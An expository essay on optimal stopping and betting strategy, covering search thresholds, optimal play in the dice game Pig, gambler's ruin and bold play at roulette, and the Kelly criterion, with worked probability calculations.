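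Real searches often break several of the assumptions at once. Ferguson describes how the astronomer Johannes Kepler spent nearly two years choosing among eleven possible wives. Kepler was drawn to the fifth but, on the advice of friends, went back and proposed to the fourth, who turned him down. He eventually married the fifth. With eleven candidates, the rule for getting the best is to pass over four and start accepting from the fifth, but Kepler clearly thought he could go back, and he didn't give up after failing to get his first choice.

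In experiments on the standard secretary problem, people tend to stop earlier than the 37% rule recommends. Bearden wonders whether this happens because of the unusual payoff, which gives nothing for the second-best candidate. Someone used to searches where a good candidate is nearly as valuable as the best would be right to stop earlier. This suspicion is reasonable, but the experiments paid only for the best candidate, so participants still lost money by stopping early.

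### How high to aim when searching takes time

In the secretary problem, the chooser loses nothing by waiting except the candidates they turn down. In other searches, the chooser often also loses time they could have spent enjoying what they had found. For example, someone who changes jobs every year in search of an excellent one may find it just before retirement. Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2025), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, model a search of this kind. The searcher has a fixed number of periods and tries strategies whose rewards are uncertain. They drop any strategy whose reward is below a threshold and keep the first one that meets it for the remaining periods. The aim is to maximize the total reward over all the periods.

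The searcher's threshold only determines when they stop searching, and rewards below it still count towards the total. As the threshold rises, the average reward first rises and then falls. A higher threshold leads to a better final strategy, but the search takes longer and leaves fewer periods in which to benefit from it. If the threshold is too high, the searcher may never find a strategy that meets it.

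The table shows how this works with 100 periods if the rewards follow a bell curve. Thresholds and rewards are in standard deviations above the average strategy. The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about one strategy in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

| Threshold | Periods spent on rejected strategies, on average | Average reward per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
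| 1.0 | 5 | 1.43 |
| 1.6 | 17 | 1.66 |
| 2.2 | 53 | 1.17 |
| 2.5 | 74 | 0.72 |

The best threshold is about 1.6, which roughly one strategy in eighteen meets. A searcher who insists on 2.5 does slightly worse than one who keeps the first strategy that is better than average. Setting the threshold too high also loses more than setting it too low by the same amount. A threshold of 2.2 loses about twice as much as one of 1.0, though both are 0.6 from the best. At 2.2, the searcher has about a one-in-four chance of finding nothing good enough in all 100 periods. Someone unsure of the best threshold should therefore aim a little low.

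More time makes it worth aiming higher, as extra rolls do in the dice game. With only 10 periods, the best threshold is about 0.65, which about a quarter of strategies meet. The model's main weakness is that the threshold is fixed. A dice player who wants the highest average refuses a 4 on the first roll but accepts one on the second, and a searcher would also do better by lowering the threshold as time runs out.

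## Pig: scoring the most points is not the same as winning

Unlike the three-roll game, the dice game Pig has two players. They take turns rolling a six-sided die, and the first to reach 100 points wins. On each turn, a player may roll as many times as they like, adding each number to a turn total. A roll of 1 ends the turn, and the player loses the turn total. If the player holds, or chooses to stop, the turn total is permanently added to their score and the opponent takes the die. The magician John Scarne first described the game in print in 1945, according to *Deriving the Optimal Strategy for the Two Dice Pig Game* (Zhu and Ma, 2022).

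### Why players hold at 20

Suppose a player has a turn total of k. If the next roll is a 1, they lose k points. The other five faces add 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, which sum to 20. One more roll therefore changes the turn total, on average, by

(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 − k/6 = (20 − k)/6

The expected gain from another roll is positive when the turn total is below 20, zero at 20 and negative above it. To get the highest average score from a turn, a player should therefore roll until the total is at least 20 and then hold. Looking one roll ahead is enough because the total keeps growing until the player rolls a 1, so once the expected gain is negative, it stays negative.

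A turn played this way averages 8.14 points. *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games* (Crocce and Mordecki, 2018) credits this result to Markus Roters. The player scores nothing on about 62% of turns and between 20 and 25 points on the others. In notes at Gettysburg College, Neller, a computer scientist who later solved the full game, attributes the argument for holding at 20 to the game designer Reiner Knizia. Knizia had already warned that some situations call for a different choice.

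The same calculation works for other versions of the game. In Math with Bad Drawings' *Pig*, players roll two dice, doubles count twice, a pair of 1s scores 25, and a single 1 ends the turn with nothing. Together, the 36 possible rolls add 265 points, and ten of them lose the turn total, k, so one more roll is worth (265 − 10k)/36 on average. A player should hold at 27 or more. This scores about 0.4 points a turn more than rolling exactly three times, which averages about 11.5.

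In one-die Pig, a player who keeps rolling until they have a given number of points has the following chances of getting them in a single turn.

| Points needed | Chance of getting them in one turn |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 20 | 38% |
| 30 | 24% |
| 50 | 10% |

### Most points, fewest turns, most wins

Roters's 1998 solution gives the highest average score in one turn. Computer simulations suggested that a player who wants to reach 100 in as few turns as possible should use a different rule, and Haigh and Roters (2000) worked out that rule in *Optimal strategy in a dice game*.

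The two rules differ because points beyond 100 are worth nothing. For example, if a player has 78 points and a turn total of 20, another roll adds no points on average. If they hold on 98, they need another 1.2 turns on average, since five turns in six will give them the last 2 points. If they roll, they finish at once five times in six. Otherwise they go back to 78 and can finish in about 2.9 more turns on average by rolling for all 22 points each time. Rolling therefore leaves an average of about 0.5 turns (one-sixth of 2.9), which is about 0.7 fewer than holding.

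*Optimal minimax strategy in a dice game* (Crocce and Mordecki, 2018) points out that neither rule uses the opponent's score, although it clearly matters to someone who wants to win. Todd Neller and Clifton Presser of Gettysburg College solved this third problem, maximizing the probability of winning, in 2004. According to Science News' *Playing Pig, Optimally*, Neller's key insight was that playing for the most points in a turn is different from playing to win. In the article's example, the player has the same 78 points and turn total of 20, and the opponent has 99. Holding wins one game in seven, because the opponent will very likely finish on the next turn, while rolling wins at least five games in six.

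A player who cares only about winning has a target to reach, and the margin of victory doesn't matter. In Pig, though, the number of points the player needs this turn depends on how soon the opponent is likely to finish.

### Calculating the chance of winning

Three numbers describe a position: the score i of the player whose turn it is, the opponent's score j, and the turn total k. Let P(i, j, k) be the probability that the player whose turn it is will win if both sides play as well as possible from then on. If i + k is at least 100, the player can hold and win, so P is 1. In every other position, the two choices have these probabilities of winning:

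Roll: (1/6) × [1 − P(j, i, 0)] + (1/6) × [P(i, j, k + 2) + P(i, j, k + 3) + ... + P(i, j, k + 6)]

Hold: 1 − P(j, i + k, 0)

The first term for rolling covers a 1, which passes the die to the opponent with the scores unchanged. The player then wins if the opponent doesn't. The other terms cover the five safe faces. If the player holds, the opponent starts a turn against a score of i + k. P(i, j, k) is the chance of winning by rolling or by holding, whichever is larger, and the right choice is the action with the larger chance. At the start of a turn, when k is zero, the player has to roll.

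The three-roll game could be solved backwards from its last roll, but Pig has no last roll. If both players roll a 1, the game returns to exactly the same position. The value of a position can therefore depend on itself. When both players have 98 points, for example, any roll except a 1 wins, and a 1 gives the opponent the same position. If x is the chance of winning for the player whose turn it is, then

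x = 5/6 + (1/6) × (1 − x) = 1 − x/6

Neller and Presser dealt with the loops by value iteration, a method that replaces a set of guesses with better ones until they stop changing. The computer carries out these steps:

1. Give every position a starting guess for P, which can be any number.
2. For each position, use the current guesses to calculate the chance of winning by rolling and by holding, and replace the old guess with the larger result.
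3. Note the largest change in any guess during this pass through the positions.
4. If that change is bigger than some tiny limit, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.
5. In each position, choose whichever of rolling and holding has the higher final value.

With both players on 98, a starting guess of 0.5 for the chance that the player about to roll wins becomes 0.917, then 0.847, 0.859 and 0.857. Each pass here cuts the error to a sixth, so the values approach 6/7. A game to 100 has 505,000 positions, and the computer updates all of them on every pass.

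Crocce and Mordecki later found a way to get exact answers without repeated guessing. Players never lose points they have banked, so the game can be solved in order, starting with the positions in which both players need only one point. For any pair of scores, everything that comes later is already known except two values, one for the start of each player's turn. Each depends on the other, which gives two equations with two unknowns. In the example with both players on 98, the two unknowns are the same and x = 6/7.

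Crocce and Mordecki also found that when both players play optimally, the first player wins 70.9% of games to 10, 53.1% of games to 100 and 51.0% of games to 1,000. Over an equal number of games as first and second player, a player using the optimal rule wins at least half, whatever the opponent does. But the optimal rule isn't necessarily the best one against a weak opponent. Zhu and Ma note that a player who knows exactly how the opponent will play may do better with a rule designed against that opponent.

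### Losing points to win the game

Suppose the player has banked 70 points and has a turn total of 24, and the opponent has 98. According to the formula, one more roll changes the turn total by an average of (20 − 24)/6, a loss of two-thirds of a point. A player who wants the highest average score should hold, which would bring their score to 94.

If the player holds, the opponent needs 2 points and wins five times in six. If the opponent rolls a 1, the player needs 6 points and wins about 74% of the time, counting the games in which both sides miss and the player gets another turn. A player who holds therefore wins 1/6 × 74%, or about 12% of the time.

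If the player instead keeps rolling until they reach 100 or roll a 1, they need 6 more points now. Rolling a 6 wins at once. After a 5 or a 4 they need 1 or 2 more points, which they get 83.3% of the time. After a 3 they get the other 3 points 80.6% of the time, and after a 2 they get the other 4 points 77.8% of the time. The chance of finishing this turn is

(1 + 0.833 + 0.833 + 0.806 + 0.778)/6 = 70.8%

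The player can still win after rolling a 1 if the opponent then fails as well, which brings the total to about 72%. Rolling loses points on average but wins almost six times as often as holding. The 24 points at risk are worth very little to the player, because an opponent on 98 will probably win before the player can use them.

In this position, a player who wanted the fewest turns should also roll. But if the player has 40 points and a turn total of 25, and the opponent again has 98, a player who wanted the fewest turns should hold, which would bring the score to 65. Holding wins only about 4% of the time, while rolling for all 35 remaining points wins about 20%. The table compares the right choices for the three aims.

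| Own score | Turn total | Opponent's score | Highest average turn | Fewest turns | Best chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 20 | 99 | Either | Roll | Roll |
| 70 | 24 | 98 | Hold | Roll | Roll |
| 40 | 25 | 98 | Hold | Hold | Roll |

### How much the simpler rules lose

For much of a game, these differences are small. Crocce and Mordecki simulated 10 million games to 200 points between a player using the optimal rule and one using the fewest-turns rule. The optimal player won 52% of them, a small lead, but one that can't be luck over that many games. The fewest-turns rule gets most of the benefit of optimal play and goes badly wrong only when the opponent is close to finishing.

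The optimal rule is too complicated to play from memory because its boundary between rolling and holding is, according to Science News, an intricate, wavy surface. In *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig*, Neller and Presser (2010) therefore looked for a simple rule that comes close to it. Their rule, "end race or keep pace", has three numbers to remember. If either player has 71 points or more, the player whose turn it is keeps rolling until they win or roll a 1. Otherwise, they hold at 21 plus one-eighth of the opponent's lead. A player who is 40 points behind holds at 26, and one who is 40 points ahead holds at 16.

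The usual published disadvantages against optimal play are 8% for "hold at 20", 4.2% for "hold at 25" and 0.9% for "end race or keep pace". The 8% seems to be the gap between the two players' win rates, averaged over who goes first, so "hold at 20" would win about 46% of games, not 42%.

Simulations in *Pig the dice game/Player*, a page on the programming site Rosetta Code, support this reading. Against a player who held at 19, the optimal player won 57% of games when going first and 51% when going second. That averages to 54%, eight points more than the opponent's 46%.

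| Rule | Published disadvantage | Approximate share of games won against optimal play |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at 20 | 8% | 46% |
| Hold at 25 | 4.2% | 47.9% |
| End race or keep pace | 0.9% | 49.6% |

Science News reports worse results for "hold at 20". The optimal player wins 58.7% of games when going first, and the "hold at 20" player wins 47.8% when going first. Averaged over who goes first, that is about 55.5% to 44.5%, a gap of 11 points. These results may be worse because of how the rule treats the end of the game, since a player who insisted on a turn total of 20 when 15 would win would lose more often. Rosetta Code's players stop as soon as they have enough to win. In the site's runs of "end race or keep pace" against optimal play, whichever went first won 53% of the time, but 10,000 games are too few to reveal the 0.9-point gap between them.

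"Hold at 25" wins more games than "hold at 20" although it averages fewer points a turn, 8.00 instead of 8.14. A player alone needs about 12.7 turns on average to reach 100 with either rule, but the number of turns varies more with "hold at 25". A player who holds at 25 needs at most four scoring turns, while one who holds at 20 almost always needs five. Holding at 25 reaches 100 within eight turns about 23% of the time, compared with about 17% for holding at 20. It also leads to more very slow games, but these matter little in a race because losing by ten turns is no worse than losing by one.

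### Two dice

The best fixed threshold for winning is also higher than the best one for scoring in two-dice Pig. In the standard two-dice game that Zhu and Ma solved, a single 1 loses the turn total, and a pair of 1s also loses the player's whole score. Of the 36 possible rolls, 25 are safe and add 200 points in total, and the other 11 lose the turn total. Ignoring the loss of the whole score, one more roll at a turn total of k gains (200 − 11k)/36 points on average, so a player who wants the most points should hold at 19. The risk of losing the banked score is a reason to hold even earlier.

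Zhu and Ma tested every fixed threshold from 10 to 35 against optimal play and found that 23 does best, winning 47.5% of games averaged over who goes first. That is about five percentage points behind the optimal player, a little more than the 4.2-point gap for "hold at 25" with one die. The exact threshold matters fairly little, since every threshold from 17 to 26 wins at least 46% of games. The optimal player wins slightly more than half of the games against any of these rules, even when going second.

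Playing to win does not make the game shorter. Zhu and Ma simulated 10 million games and found that two optimal players took a combined 23.7 turns on average, compared with 23.4 when one of them held at 23. They suggest that playing for the best chance of winning can also mean rolling more 1s, including the pairs that wipe out a player's score.

### More risk as the opponent gets closer

When both players have low scores, the optimal rule is close to "hold at 20". Crocce and Mordecki explain that a player who is far from the goal does best to take the largest steps possible on average. In a game to 100, the first score an optimal player banks is at least 21, according to Presser's *Pig Visualizations*.

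As the opponent's score rises, the optimal player takes more risk, because banked points help only if the opponent doesn't win before the player's next turn. An opponent on 50 has about a 10% chance of getting the other 50 points in one turn, so the player will probably get another chance. An opponent on 98 finishes 83% of the time, so a player who holds can't win more than one game in six, however many points they bank. A player who keeps rolling can win immediately by reaching 100. A hockey team that is a goal behind with a minute left is in a similar position, because conceding another goal changes very little.

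In the game to 200, Crocce and Mordecki found that a player whose opponent has 187 or more should never hold before reaching the goal. An opponent on 187 needs 13 points and has a 51% chance of getting them in one turn. The rule applies even to a player who has banked nothing and would have to score 200 points in a single turn. The chance of doing so is about one in 9,000, but that is a better chance of winning than the player would have by banking 20 points at a time and hoping that the opponent fails on every turn in between.

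The player's own score matters too. Science News reports that when the opponent has 30 points, a player with a low score should take greater risks to catch up, and one with a high score should play much more conservatively. The leader has less reason to take risks because the opponent will probably need several more turns to win.

### Changing what counts as winning

Crocce and Mordecki also solved two games with the same die but different objectives. In the first, a player must reach exactly 200, and a turn that would take them past it ends with no points for that turn. Far from the goal, the optimal rule is again close to "hold at 20". Near the goal, an optimal player never takes as much risk as in the ordinary game.

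Their reason is that a player never has more than a one in six chance of winning in a turn. That is the limit for a single roll, but the chance over a whole turn can be somewhat higher. A player who needs exactly 6 points can roll a 6, a 2 and a 4 in either order, two 3s, or three 2s, for a total chance of about 25%, and no other number of points is easier to hit. The argument still works with the higher figure, because an opponent who finishes at most about a quarter of the time is much less dangerous than one who finishes 83% of the time. Handing over the die is therefore never as bad as it is in the ordinary game.

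Players are more willing than usual to roll when their score and turn total add up to 194, because the next roll can't overshoot and a 6 wins the game. At 196, a 4 wins but a 1, a 5 or a 6 ends the turn, so the chance of losing the turn total rises from one in six to one in two.

In the second game, the loser pays the winner the difference between 200 and the loser's score. A player whose score plus current turn total is close to the goal should then keep rolling, whatever the opponent's score. In the ordinary game, a player with a huge lead can safely hold because the opponent is unlikely to catch up. When the margin counts, holding gives the opponent another turn to score, which tends to reduce the payment, by around 8 points if the opponent plays for the highest average score.

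### A game with no single best rule

The gap between a high average score and a high chance of winning also appears in a game where players don't decide when to stop. *Ten times eighteen* (Böcker, 2012) analyses a game in which a player rolls three dice ten times and writes each sum in one of ten slots, numbered 1 to 10. Each sum is multiplied by its slot number, so the player wants high sums in high slots, but has to place each sum before rolling again.

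Placing the sums in slots at random averages 577.5 points. Böcker calculated the placement rule with the highest average, 642.2 points. Even a player who knew all ten sums in advance would average 652.9.

The rule that averages 642.2 does not give the best chance of winning when two players place the same rolls and the higher score wins. Böcker argues that a player who knows the opponent uses it can gain an advantage by aiming to finish a few points ahead in most games, because the size of a defeat doesn't matter. For instance, a player who won nine games out of ten by 2 points and lost the tenth by 50 would average 3.2 points a game less than the opponent.

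Böcker did not construct such a rule, and expects the highest-scoring rule to be hard to beat. There may also be no way of placing the sums that is best against every opponent. One rule could beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first, as in rock, paper, scissors.

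## A gambler who needs a fixed sum

Unlike a Pig player, who can't choose how many points a roll is worth, a roulette player chooses the size of every bet, so they can take one large risk or many small ones. Suppose a gambler has $100, needs $200, and can bet only on red at American roulette. Red covers 18 of the wheel's 38 pockets, and a winning bet earns a profit equal to the stake. Because the gambler needs the full $200, finishing with $190 is no better than finishing with nothing.

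A single bet of $100 succeeds 47.4% of the time. A gambler who bets $1 at a time until they have either $200 or nothing succeeds roughly once in 37,650 attempts.

### Why small bets fail

Both figures come from the gambler's-ruin formula, which Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives by looking one bet ahead. Write p for the chance of winning a bet, q for the chance of losing it, and f(x) for the chance of reaching a target of a dollars from x dollars with $1 bets. After one bet the gambler has either x + 1 or x − 1 dollars, so

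f(x) = p × f(x + 1) + q × f(x − 1)

Since p and q add up to 1, this rearranges to

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) × [f(x) − f(x − 1)]

Each extra dollar in hand therefore raises the chance by q/p times as much as the dollar before it. On red, q/p is 20/18, or 10/9. The chance has to climb from 0 with no money to 1 at the target, and adding up the steps gives

f(x) = [(q/p)^x − 1] / [(q/p)^a − 1]

In a fair game, each extra unit of money raises the chance of reaching the target by the same amount, so the chance is x/a. When the target is twice the starting sum, the formula shortens to 1 / [(q/p)^x + 1], where x is the starting sum divided by the stake. With $1 bets, x is 100 and (10/9)^100 is about 37,649, so the chance is about 1 in 37,650. With a single $100 bet, x is 1 and the chance is 1 / (10/9 + 1), or 9/19.

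| Stake | Chance of reaching $200 | Average total staked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 47.4% | $100 | $5.26 |
| $50 | 44.8% | $199 | $10.50 |
| $25 | 39.6% | $395 | $20.77 |
| $10 | 25.9% | $918 | $48.29 |
| $5 | 10.8% | $1,488 | $78.32 |
| $1 | 0.003% | $1,900 | $99.99 |

The last two columns explain the second. On average the house keeps 1/19 of every dollar staked, whatever the size of the bets. A gambler who makes one $100 bet loses $5.26 on average. One who makes $1 bets stakes the same money repeatedly, about $1,900 in all, and the house takes its share each time. Since the gambler finishes with either $200 or nothing, the chance of success is the average final sum divided by $200, so staking more in total lowers the chance.

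With more bets, the average loss grows faster than the typical effect of luck. After n bets of $1, the average loss is n/19 dollars, while luck typically moves the result by about √n dollars either way. After 100 bets, the gambler is about $5 behind, give or take $10, and could easily be ahead. After 1,900 bets, they are $100 behind, give or take $44. *Goal problems in gambling theory* (Hill, 1999) describes small bets as making the average trend look almost deterministic, which is bad for the gambler when the trend is downward.

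Small bets do make the money last. Siegrist mentions free drinks as a possible reason to want that.

### Bold play

The table suggests that bigger bets are better in an unfair game. The extreme case is *bold play*, in which the gambler always stakes everything they have, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. *Timid play* means staking the minimum every time.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in their 1965 book on gambling that no way of choosing the stakes gives a better chance of reaching the target than bold play. The theorem applies when each bet pays even money and wins with the same probability, at most one half, whatever happened before. The gambler must also be free to stake any part of their money, be able to keep betting for as long as they like, and care only about reaching the target.

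The proof relies on the fact that any plan is optimal if the gambler can never improve the chance of success by making one bet of a different size and then returning to the plan. For example, if a gambler with $100 bet $50 first and played boldly afterwards, their chance would fall from 47.4% to 46.1%.

Under bold play only the ratio of the gambler's money to the target matters, so let x be the fraction of the target that they have and F(x) the chance of success. Siegrist gives the equation

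F(x) = p × F(2x) if x is at most 1/2

F(x) = p + q × F(2x − 1) if x is at least 1/2

with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. Below the halfway point the gambler bets everything and must win to stay in the game. Above it, a win finishes the job, and a loss leaves them with 2x − 1. A gambler with $150 who needs $200 bets $50, and if that loses they bet the remaining $100, which gives 0.474 + 0.526 × 0.474, or 72.3%. With $1 bets the same gambler would succeed only about 0.5% of the time, even though they started with three-quarters of the money.

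Random's *Optimal Strategies*, part of an online course in probability, shows that no plan for an unfair game can give a better chance than the fraction x. Bold play at roulette comes close to this limit. The gambler with $100 has a chance only 2.6 percentage points lower than in a fair game.

The equation can also be solved when the gambler might go round in circles. Suppose they have $2, need $6, and win each bet with a 0.4 chance. Bold play means betting the $2 and, after a win, betting $2 of the $4. If the second bet loses, they are back at $2. So

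F(1/3) = 0.4 × F(2/3)

F(2/3) = 0.4 + 0.6 × F(1/3)

Solving the two equations gives F(1/3) = 0.16/0.76, or 21.1%. With $1 bets, the gambler's-ruin formula gives (1.5² − 1)/(1.5⁶ − 1), or 12.0%.

If the gambler has time for only four bets, bold play gives the best possible chance of reaching the sum, 19.84%. They succeed by winning the first two bets (0.16) or by winning, losing, then winning twice (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.0384). The four-bet limit lowers their chance only slightly because bold play usually ends quickly. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves that bold play remains optimal with limited playing time if the chance of winning each bet is at most one half and the bet pays even money or less.

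House limits on stakes can matter more. If a gambler needs $200, a maximum bet of $50 changes little. They should still use bold play, which means betting as much as they can without exceeding what they need to reach the target. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, show that bold play remains best when the limit is the target divided by a whole number, but can fail at limits in between, such as $45. According to *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, a first bet slightly below the limit can then be better than one at the limit, if the chance of winning each bet is small enough. The same paper credits Dubins with showing that bold play can also fail when the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has.

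### More than one best plan

The gambler does not always have to bet as much as possible. Dubins proved this as a graduate student, surprising Savage, who was then his teacher.

The gambler with $2 who needs $6 has a second plan that is just as good. They play boldly for $3, half the target, and then bet the $3 all at once. They start by betting $1, which takes them to $3 if they win. If they lose, they bet their remaining $1 to try to get back to $2. Their chance of reaching $3 is 0.4/0.76, or 52.6%, and multiplying by the 0.4 chance of winning the last bet gives 21.1% again. The plan also matches bold play's 19.84% when the gambler is limited to four bets.

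The second plan works because it is bold play at half the size. Below the halfway point, a bold gambler has to reach the halfway point and win one more bet, in either order. Above the halfway point, a gambler following the second plan sets aside half the target and plays boldly with the rest. If that money runs out, they bet all of the half they set aside.

Splitting each half into halves again gives a third optimal plan, and repeating this gives infinitely many. Siegrist notes that the later plans can take many more bets, and a gambler who enjoys playing could choose one of them without lowering the chance of reaching the target, if the casino accepted the unusual bet sizes. But every optimal plan requires a gambler with exactly half the target, such as $100 out of $200, to bet it all.

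### When the odds favour the gambler

If the chance of winning each bet is above one half, small bets are better by the same formula. Suppose a gambler with $10 needs $20 and wins each even-money bet 55% of the time. One bet of $10 succeeds 55% of the time. With $1 bets, q/p is 0.45/0.55, and the chance of reaching $20 is 1 / (0.818¹⁰ + 1), or about 88%. Bets of 50 cents raise it to about 98%.

The gambler now has the advantage the casino had before, and it builds up with every dollar staked. If there is a minimum bet, timid play is optimal, a result Hill credits to Leo Breiman. If there is no minimum, Siegrist shows that no optimal plan exists, because the gambler can always improve the chance of reaching the sum by making smaller bets, and can get as close to certainty as they like.

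| Chance of winning each bet | Best plan with no time limit | Chance of turning $10 into $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 18/38 | One bet of $10 | 47.4% |
| 1/2 | Any plan that ends at $20 or nothing | 50% |
| 55% | Smallest bet allowed ($1) | 88% |

### Running out of time

With a 55% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who bets $1 at a time needs about 76 bets on average to finish. If they can make only three bets, they can't win more than $3 this way, so they have to make larger bets.

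The best plan for three bets starts with a $5 bet. If it wins, the gambler has $15 and bets $5 again. If that second bet loses, they stake the remaining $10 on the third. If the first bet loses, they must stake everything on each of the other two. They reach $20 whenever they win at least two of the three bets, which happens 57.5% of the time.

The same idea works for any odd number of bets, if the gambler can divide stakes as finely as they like. They can arrange the stakes so that they finish with $20 if they win more bets than they lose, and with nothing otherwise. No plan does better, because a gambler who starts with half the target can't succeed more than half the time on a fair coin. Any plan therefore works on at most half of the possible sequences of wins and losses. The best plan works on the most likely half, and with a 55% chance of winning each bet, those are the sequences with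 more wins than losses.

The next table shows the right stake for a gambler who has $10 at the time.

| Bets left | Stake | Chance of reaching $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | $0.80 | 84% |
| 25 | $1.61 | 69% |
| 11 | $2.46 | 63% |
| 3 | $5.00 | 57.5% |
| 1 | $10.00 | 55% |

A gambler who is still at $10 as the bets run out has to raise the stake each time and play boldly on the last bet. The stakes don't depend on the size of the advantage. They are the same with a 51% chance of winning each bet as with a 70% chance, because the same half of the sequences is most likely in both cases.

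Martin Kulldorff studied favourable games with a time limit in 1993, and Browne, in *Reaching goals by a deadline* (1999), solved the problem for an investor who can move money between risky and safe assets at any moment. For an investor with wealth w, a goal g and T years left, the best chance of success is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(w/g) + γ√T)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z, Φ⁻¹ undoes it, and γ is the risky asset's average yearly return above the safe rate, divided by its volatility (the typical size of its yearly swings). The goal must be adjusted for the interest safe money would earn. An investor with half the goal and a γ of 0.4 has about a 90% chance of reaching it with ten years left and about 66% with one year left. As the deadline approaches, the chance falls toward 50%, as in a fair game, because there is less time for the advantage to build up.

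Getting that last 50% takes extreme bets. Under the formula for the stake in *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013), an investor who has half the goal should hold about four times their wealth in an asset with 20% volatility when a year is left, and about 76 times when a day is left, which is more than anyone could borrow. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026) describes this as a gambling effect near the deadline and rules it out by limiting the share of wealth the investor can risk. Browne's formula is therefore best read as an upper limit and is a poor guide to the final days.

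A puzzle in *Rational Gambling*, published in Communications of the ACM, shows the effect with small numbers. A gambler with $100 wants to double it by betting on a fair coin that pays a profit of $1.50 for every dollar staked. With two rounds, the best chance is about one half, for instance by betting $70 first. With three rounds, they can bet $67 first and stop if they win. If they lose, they stake the remaining $33 and, if that wins, the whole $82.50, which takes them past $200 if it wins too. This second route adds 1/8 to the 1/2 chance of winning the first bet, for a total of 62.5%. A first bet of $19 can give the same total, since it leaves enough money for two more chances to reach $200 after a win and one after a loss.

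Some gamblers want to finish soon even without a deadline. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) tests a mixed plan for favourable games, in which the gambler bets a fixed fraction of their money until they are close to the goal and then plays boldly. Switching somewhat early shortens the game but slightly raises the risk of losing everything. Switching too early lowers the chance of winning and makes the game longer, presumably because failed bold bets set the gambler far back.

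### The Kelly criterion

Many gamblers and investors choose their stakes with the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. On an even-money bet with a chance p of winning, a Kelly bettor stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of their money, which is 10% if the chance is 55%. If the bet pays b dollars for every dollar staked, the fraction is p − (1 − p)/b. At roulette this fraction is negative, so a Kelly bettor who has $100 and needs $200 stakes nothing and is certain to fail.

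The usual argument for the criterion is about the long run. A gambler who stakes a fraction w of their money on each of N even-money bets, and wins S of them, multiplies their money by

(1 + w)^S × (1 − w)^(N − S)

As N grows, the share of winning bets approaches p. The fraction 2p − 1 then gives the fastest growth, and a gambler who uses it will almost surely end up ahead of someone who always uses a different fraction. *Portfolio Optimization for Binary Options Based on Relative Entropy* states that the wager must be repeated without end for this to hold.

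This argument doesn't cover a single bet, where the share of wins can only be 0 or 1, but another one does. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* points out that the Kelly fraction also maximises expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Such a person should stake 10% even if they will never bet again, but this gives people who value money differently no reason to do the same. With $10 and one even-money bet that has a 55% chance of winning, a risk-neutral gambler should stake all $10, and so should someone who needs $20. Someone who needs $12 should stake $2.

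The ACM puzzle also allows a direct comparison. In it, a gambler stakes the same fraction of their money each round and stops once they have doubled it. The aim is to find the fraction that gives the best chance of doubling. The Kelly fractions in the table come from the formula above.

| Rounds | Chance of winning each | Best fixed fraction | Chance of doubling | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
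| 10 | 50% | 67% | 61% | 17% |
| 100 | 50% | 11% | 92% | 17% |
| 100 | 45% | 14% | 71% | 8% |

With ten rounds, the gambler should stake four times the Kelly fraction. With a hundred rounds and a fair coin, they should stake less than the Kelly fraction, which would typically multiply their money by about 7.7. They need only to double it, so they can trade some of that growth for safety. If the chance of winning each round is 45%, staking the Kelly fraction for a hundred rounds would typically leave them with only 1.7 times their starting money, so they have to take more risk. The best fraction therefore depends on how much growth the target requires in the time available.

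The three-round plan, with its 62.5% chance of reaching the sum, is better than staking the best fixed fraction over ten rounds. A gambler who always stakes 67% of their money can never go all in on the last bet, so they may end short of the sum with money left unstaked.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2018), in *The Art of the Overbet*, argues that people should usually bet less than the Kelly fraction, but far more than that when failing to win would be a disaster or when being able to keep betting isn't worth much. One example is a founder who couldn't meet payroll and bet the company's remaining funds in Las Vegas. Mowshowitz says the company was UPS, but a commenter traced the story to Fred Smith of FedEx, who turned $5,000 into $27,000 at the tables and paid the fuel bill. If the company would otherwise have closed, the $5,000 was worth very little to Smith unless it grew.

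Mowshowitz also gives a less dramatic and probably more common example. Professional sports bettors with bankrolls of tens of thousands of dollars often risk only 1–3% on each bet. Rent and food then use up most of their profits even in good months, so the bankroll hardly grows. Stakes that would be sensible for someone with no expenses leave them almost no chance of making a living from betting.

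### Avoiding ruin, and choosing when to quit

Some people have no target and only want to avoid going broke. Guilmant, Luca and colleagues (2026), in *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games*, study an investor who chooses one of a few gambles in every round, forever, and wants to minimize the chance of ever running out of money. The investor can't change the size of a gamble.

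In their example, gamble A gains $10 or loses $1 with equal chances, and gamble B gains $1 three times in four and otherwise loses $1. A gains $4.50 on average and B only $0.50. But an investor with $1 who takes A has a one-in-two chance of immediate ruin, while one who always takes B has only a one-in-three chance of ever being ruined. B is better for avoiding ruin however rich the investor is. Each extra dollar cuts the risk of ruin to a third of its previous level if they always take B, but only to about half if they always take A. With $5, the risk is about 0.4% with B and 3.1% with A.

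When every gamble gains on average and none can gain more than $1 at a time, a rich enough investor can stick to one gamble if it cuts the risk of ruin faster than the others with each extra dollar. Earlier research had shown that if two gambles tie, the investor may need to keep using both, however rich they become. In 2012 Antonín Kučera conjectured that the best choices would still eventually follow a repeating pattern, such as A, B, A, B as wealth rises a dollar at a time.

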